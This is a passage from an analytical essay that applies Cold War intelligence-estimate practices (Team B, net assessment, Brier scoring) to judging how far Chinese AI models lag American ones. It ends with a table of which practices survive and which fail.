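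Dissent was not always informative. In 1960 Air Force intelligence dissented, arguing that the Soviets were seeking decisive military superiority, and Garthoff finds the same objection in most National Intelligence Estimates on the subject for the next thirty years. In 1964 the Air Force forecast 600 to 900 Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1970. That was closer than the agreed estimate of 400 to 700, but the actual number was far outside both ranges.

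In 1976, members of a presidential advisory board thought the NIEs were complacent, and George Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed to let outsiders write a rival estimate using the same secret data. Three "B" teams studied Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives (Los Angeles Times, 1993). The strategic objectives team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known simply as Team B.

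Team B was deliberately hard-line, and many of its specific claims turned out to be wrong. It suggested that the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but Garthoff puts the real number at 235. The Space Review says the Soviets built almost 500 over the life of the programme, so Team B's figure was about right for a much later date.

Team B also expected a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. It saw no sign that the civilian economy was restraining Soviet strategic forces, though Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. It found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way of detecting submarines, and treated that absence as ominous.

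Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He wasn't a neutral judge, since he had worked on the National Intelligence Estimates himself and later on the arms talks that Team B's supporters disliked, but the number of bombers doesn't depend on his opinion.

Team B had defenders, including its chairman, Pipes. His *Team B* attributed the American belief that nuclear weapons were useful only for deterrence to a group of scientists. He thought the CIA had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders shared this belief. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of the report by Team B, whose members said they had tried to assess the evidence objectively.

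Pipes's argument has some merit, since the forecasts of the 1960s were too low partly because the estimators thought the Soviets wanted only a deterrent. Team B recognised this as mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as you do, but replaced it with a belief that was no better tested, that the Soviets were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. In its report, Team B considered what the Soviets were striving for "without trying to assess their chances of success", so no count of missiles could have proved the report wrong.

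The Senate Intelligence Committee later examined whether the experiment had improved the NIEs. Senators Gary Hart, Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Malcolm Wallop added separate views to its study, *The National Intelligence Estimates-A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability and Objectives*.

Competing teams could do better with AI than they did in 1976 because they can settle some of their arguments by downloading GLM-5.2 and running the same tests. The organisers should choose one team that expects China to be further ahead than the official estimate and one that expects it to be further behind, and require dated forecasts from each. Team B's bomber forecast took more than seven years to be proved wrong, while a forecast about Moonshot's next model could be proved wrong in six months. Disputes about what Beijing ultimately wants can't be tested this way, and two teams arguing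 about that would probably do no better than the teams in 1976.

### Net assessment

A net assessment compares the strengths and weaknesses of both sides. National Intelligence Estimates mostly described the Soviet side, which could make ordinary Soviet behaviour look extraordinary.

Between 1968 and 1972 the Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers to its nuclear forces, a buildup that Team B and others called unprecedented. Garthoff points out that the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years. The Soviets passed the Americans in ICBM launchers in 1969, but in about 1970 the Americans began fitting some of their missiles with several warheads each. In 1980 the United States had 9,200 long-range warheads to the Soviets' 6,000. Someone who counted only launchers would have thought the United States had fallen behind.

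The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose China's best model is six months behind the best American one, and the American armed forces take 18 months to put a new model into use while the Chinese take nine (both delays are invented). American troops then have a model 18 months behind the American frontier, and Chinese troops have one 15 months behind it (nine months of delay plus the six-month lag). Chinese troops are three months ahead in the field even though China's laboratories are six months behind. An estimate that gave only the laboratory lag would miss the comparison that matters to a general.

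The main new difficulty is on the American side, because no official has a full list of what American companies' unreleased models can do. A net assessment of AI therefore has to estimate American capabilities too, and give that estimate its own range of error.

The Cipher Brief column on DeepSeek proposes that the National Intelligence Council prepare net assessments of technology trends and brief Congress and the public on them once a year. The council would draw on private companies at home and in allied countries. The proposed assessments are closer to a list of the technologies that will matter than to a comparison of two countries. An annual report would also be too slow for AI, since time horizons grow about tenfold in a year at the rate METR measures. A shorter comparison every three months would be more useful.

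Estimates should also cover allies. *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023) includes assessments of both allies and adversaries among the continuing tasks of American intelligence. Estimates of AI can hardly leave allies out, because the most advanced American chips come largely from factories in Taiwan.

### Scoring past estimates

From 1955 to 1962 Kent and his deputy, Abbot Smith, oversaw about 150 "validity studies" of earlier estimates. According to Marchio, the studies generally sorted judgements into those that had held up, those that had not and those that nobody could yet assess. Estimates on Soviet guided missiles, for example, could not yet be assessed because so little new evidence had arrived. The most revealing study, in 1958, covered more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union and found that the most important errors came from resistance to the idea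 that the Soviet bloc would change.

The studies gave no overall percentages, and Kent was relieved when they gradually stopped. Abbot Smith's *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* tries to explain why he could never tell people his score. There were about 25,000 judgements to check, many of them conditional and others so easy that getting them right proved nothing. Few people would call a forecast of 500 missiles wrong if the Soviets built 510, but Smith asked how many more missiles would make it wrong. The CIA's *1967's Estimative Record* raises the same problem about a weapon that arrives a year early or late. In the 1970s someone scored political forecasts for a year, and half of the events never reached a clear outcome.

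Better questions remove much of this trouble. If analysts say there is an 80 per cent chance that a number will fall between 400 and 700, it either does or doesn't. They can then use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

B = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to each event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Someone who always says 80 per cent scores 0.16 if 80 per cent of the events happen. If only 60 per cent happen, the score is 0.28, which is worse than always saying 50 per cent.

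AI makes this practice much more useful. The agencies had to wait almost six years to check their October 1964 forecast for mid-1970. In the meantime they issued five more annual forecasts and repeated the long-range error before they could learn from it.

Suppose an office follows four Chinese developers that each release a major model twice a year. It makes ten forecasts about each release, so it can check 80 forecasts a year. If it gives every event an 80 per cent chance, about 64 should happen, and if only 48 did, that would be strong evidence of overconfidence. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because a strong model tends to do well on most tests. The office might learn only about as much as it would from eight independent forecasts, one for each release, but that is still far better than getting one answer after six years.

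A good score on forecasts of public models would be little evidence that the office can judge secret military ones. Marchio notes that Cold War estimates were generally more accurate on measurable subjects than on politics, and over two or three years than over longer periods. An office that scored only its short-term forecasts of measurable subjects would overestimate its overall accuracy.

Forecasts can also change what happens. The agencies once expected Brazil to move further to the left, and it did not, partly because the United States decided to give it substantial economic aid. If analysts warn that China is about to catch up and Washington responds by tightening chip controls, the warning may prove wrong because officials acted on it. Analysts should therefore state the policy they are assuming, for example, that the chip rule of November 2026 stays in force.

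Evaluators also change their tests. CAISI used ARC-AGI-2 to evaluate V4 Pro in the spring but not GLM-5.2 in July, which would have left any forecast of CAISI's next ARC-AGI-2 score unresolved. With open-weight models, the forecasting office can run the test itself.

### What no longer works

In 1961 the agencies could wait for Corona satellite photographs to settle whether there was a missile gap. No single source is likely to settle the comparable questions about AI, because downloaded models, company accounts and satellite images each provide evidence on a different question.

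Waiting for firm evidence also causes delay. Kent thought the agencies should reopen an NIE only when the subject was still important and firm new evidence pointed to a significant change. A full NIE, including the one on Cuba, passed through at least eight stages of drafting and review. If an AI estimate took two months to go through the same stages, time horizons growing at METR's rate would increase by nearly half before it was finished. It would be better to give each estimate an expiry date and replace it on schedule, whether or not anything dramatic had happened.

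Multi-year projections from production rates also fail, at least for capability. Even in 1960, the main NIE on the Soviet Union warned that certainty fell off markedly in the later years of a five-year forecast. With AI it falls off much faster. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 1,000-fold in three years, but if they double every five months, only about 150-fold. A range that reflected this uncertainty would be too wide to be useful, which was Garthoff's complaint about the 1970 forecast of 1,350 to 2,100 launchers. Projections still make sense for data centres and power supplies, because these facilities take a long time to build.

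Finally, estimates should drop the single number for the gap, though officials will probably miss it most. The gap depends on what is measured. The Soviet Union was ahead in launchers but behind in warheads, and V4 Pro was two or eight months behind, depending on the tests. An estimate should give a few dated lags, for example in hacking, software and science, with separate figures for unreleased models and for military use.

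### Where the three views would disagree

People who think the Cold War lessons carry over could object that photographs, rather than good estimating habits, ended the missile gap. If AI has no equivalent to those photographs, careful wording and scoring may make the estimates more honest without making them right. This objection is serious for models that only the Chinese state can use, but it matters less for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can test.

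Critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons might distrust net assessment, because asking who is ahead assumes a race. Ranking models would encourage that assumption. A comparison that also covers how well each country uses AI would come closer to what these critics think matters.

Supporters of new monitoring instruments would be the most likely to dispute that some Cold War practices no longer work. If governments could monitor what chips were doing, analysts might have something to count again. That could work in countries that cooperate, but China would have to agree to the monitoring or fail to notice it. Supporters might also want one headline number to show Congress each quarter, which would do little harm if the date, the tests and the separate lags appeared beside it.

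| Practice | Cold War lesson | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| State probabilities in defined terms | "Serious possibility" meant anything from 20 to 80 per cent | Survives in changed form | The event needs defining as well as the odds |
| Separate observation from projection | Current figures held up better than forecasts | Survives | Open models add observations, but military use stays mostly hidden |
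| Avoid mirror-imaging | The Cuba estimate of 1962 | Survives | Chinese developers have different aims from American ones and from each other |
| Don't overcorrect | Low missile forecasts, then the alarm of the 1970s | Survives | Frequent releases give more chances to overreact |
| Record dissent and use competing teams | Team B saw a real weakness and made new errors | Survives in changed form | Teams can test the same model and make dated forecasts |
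| Make net assessments | Launchers and warheads gave opposite impressions | Survives in changed form | Washington must also estimate American companies' models |
| Score past estimates | Missile forecasts took years to check | Survives | New models provide answers within months |
| Wait for one decisive source | Corona settled the missile gap | Fails | Each source shows only part of the picture |
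| Project years ahead from production rates | The bomber gap | Fails | Better methods change what each chip can do |
| Give one number for the gap | The missile gap | Fails | The lag depends on the skill, the test and who is using the model |
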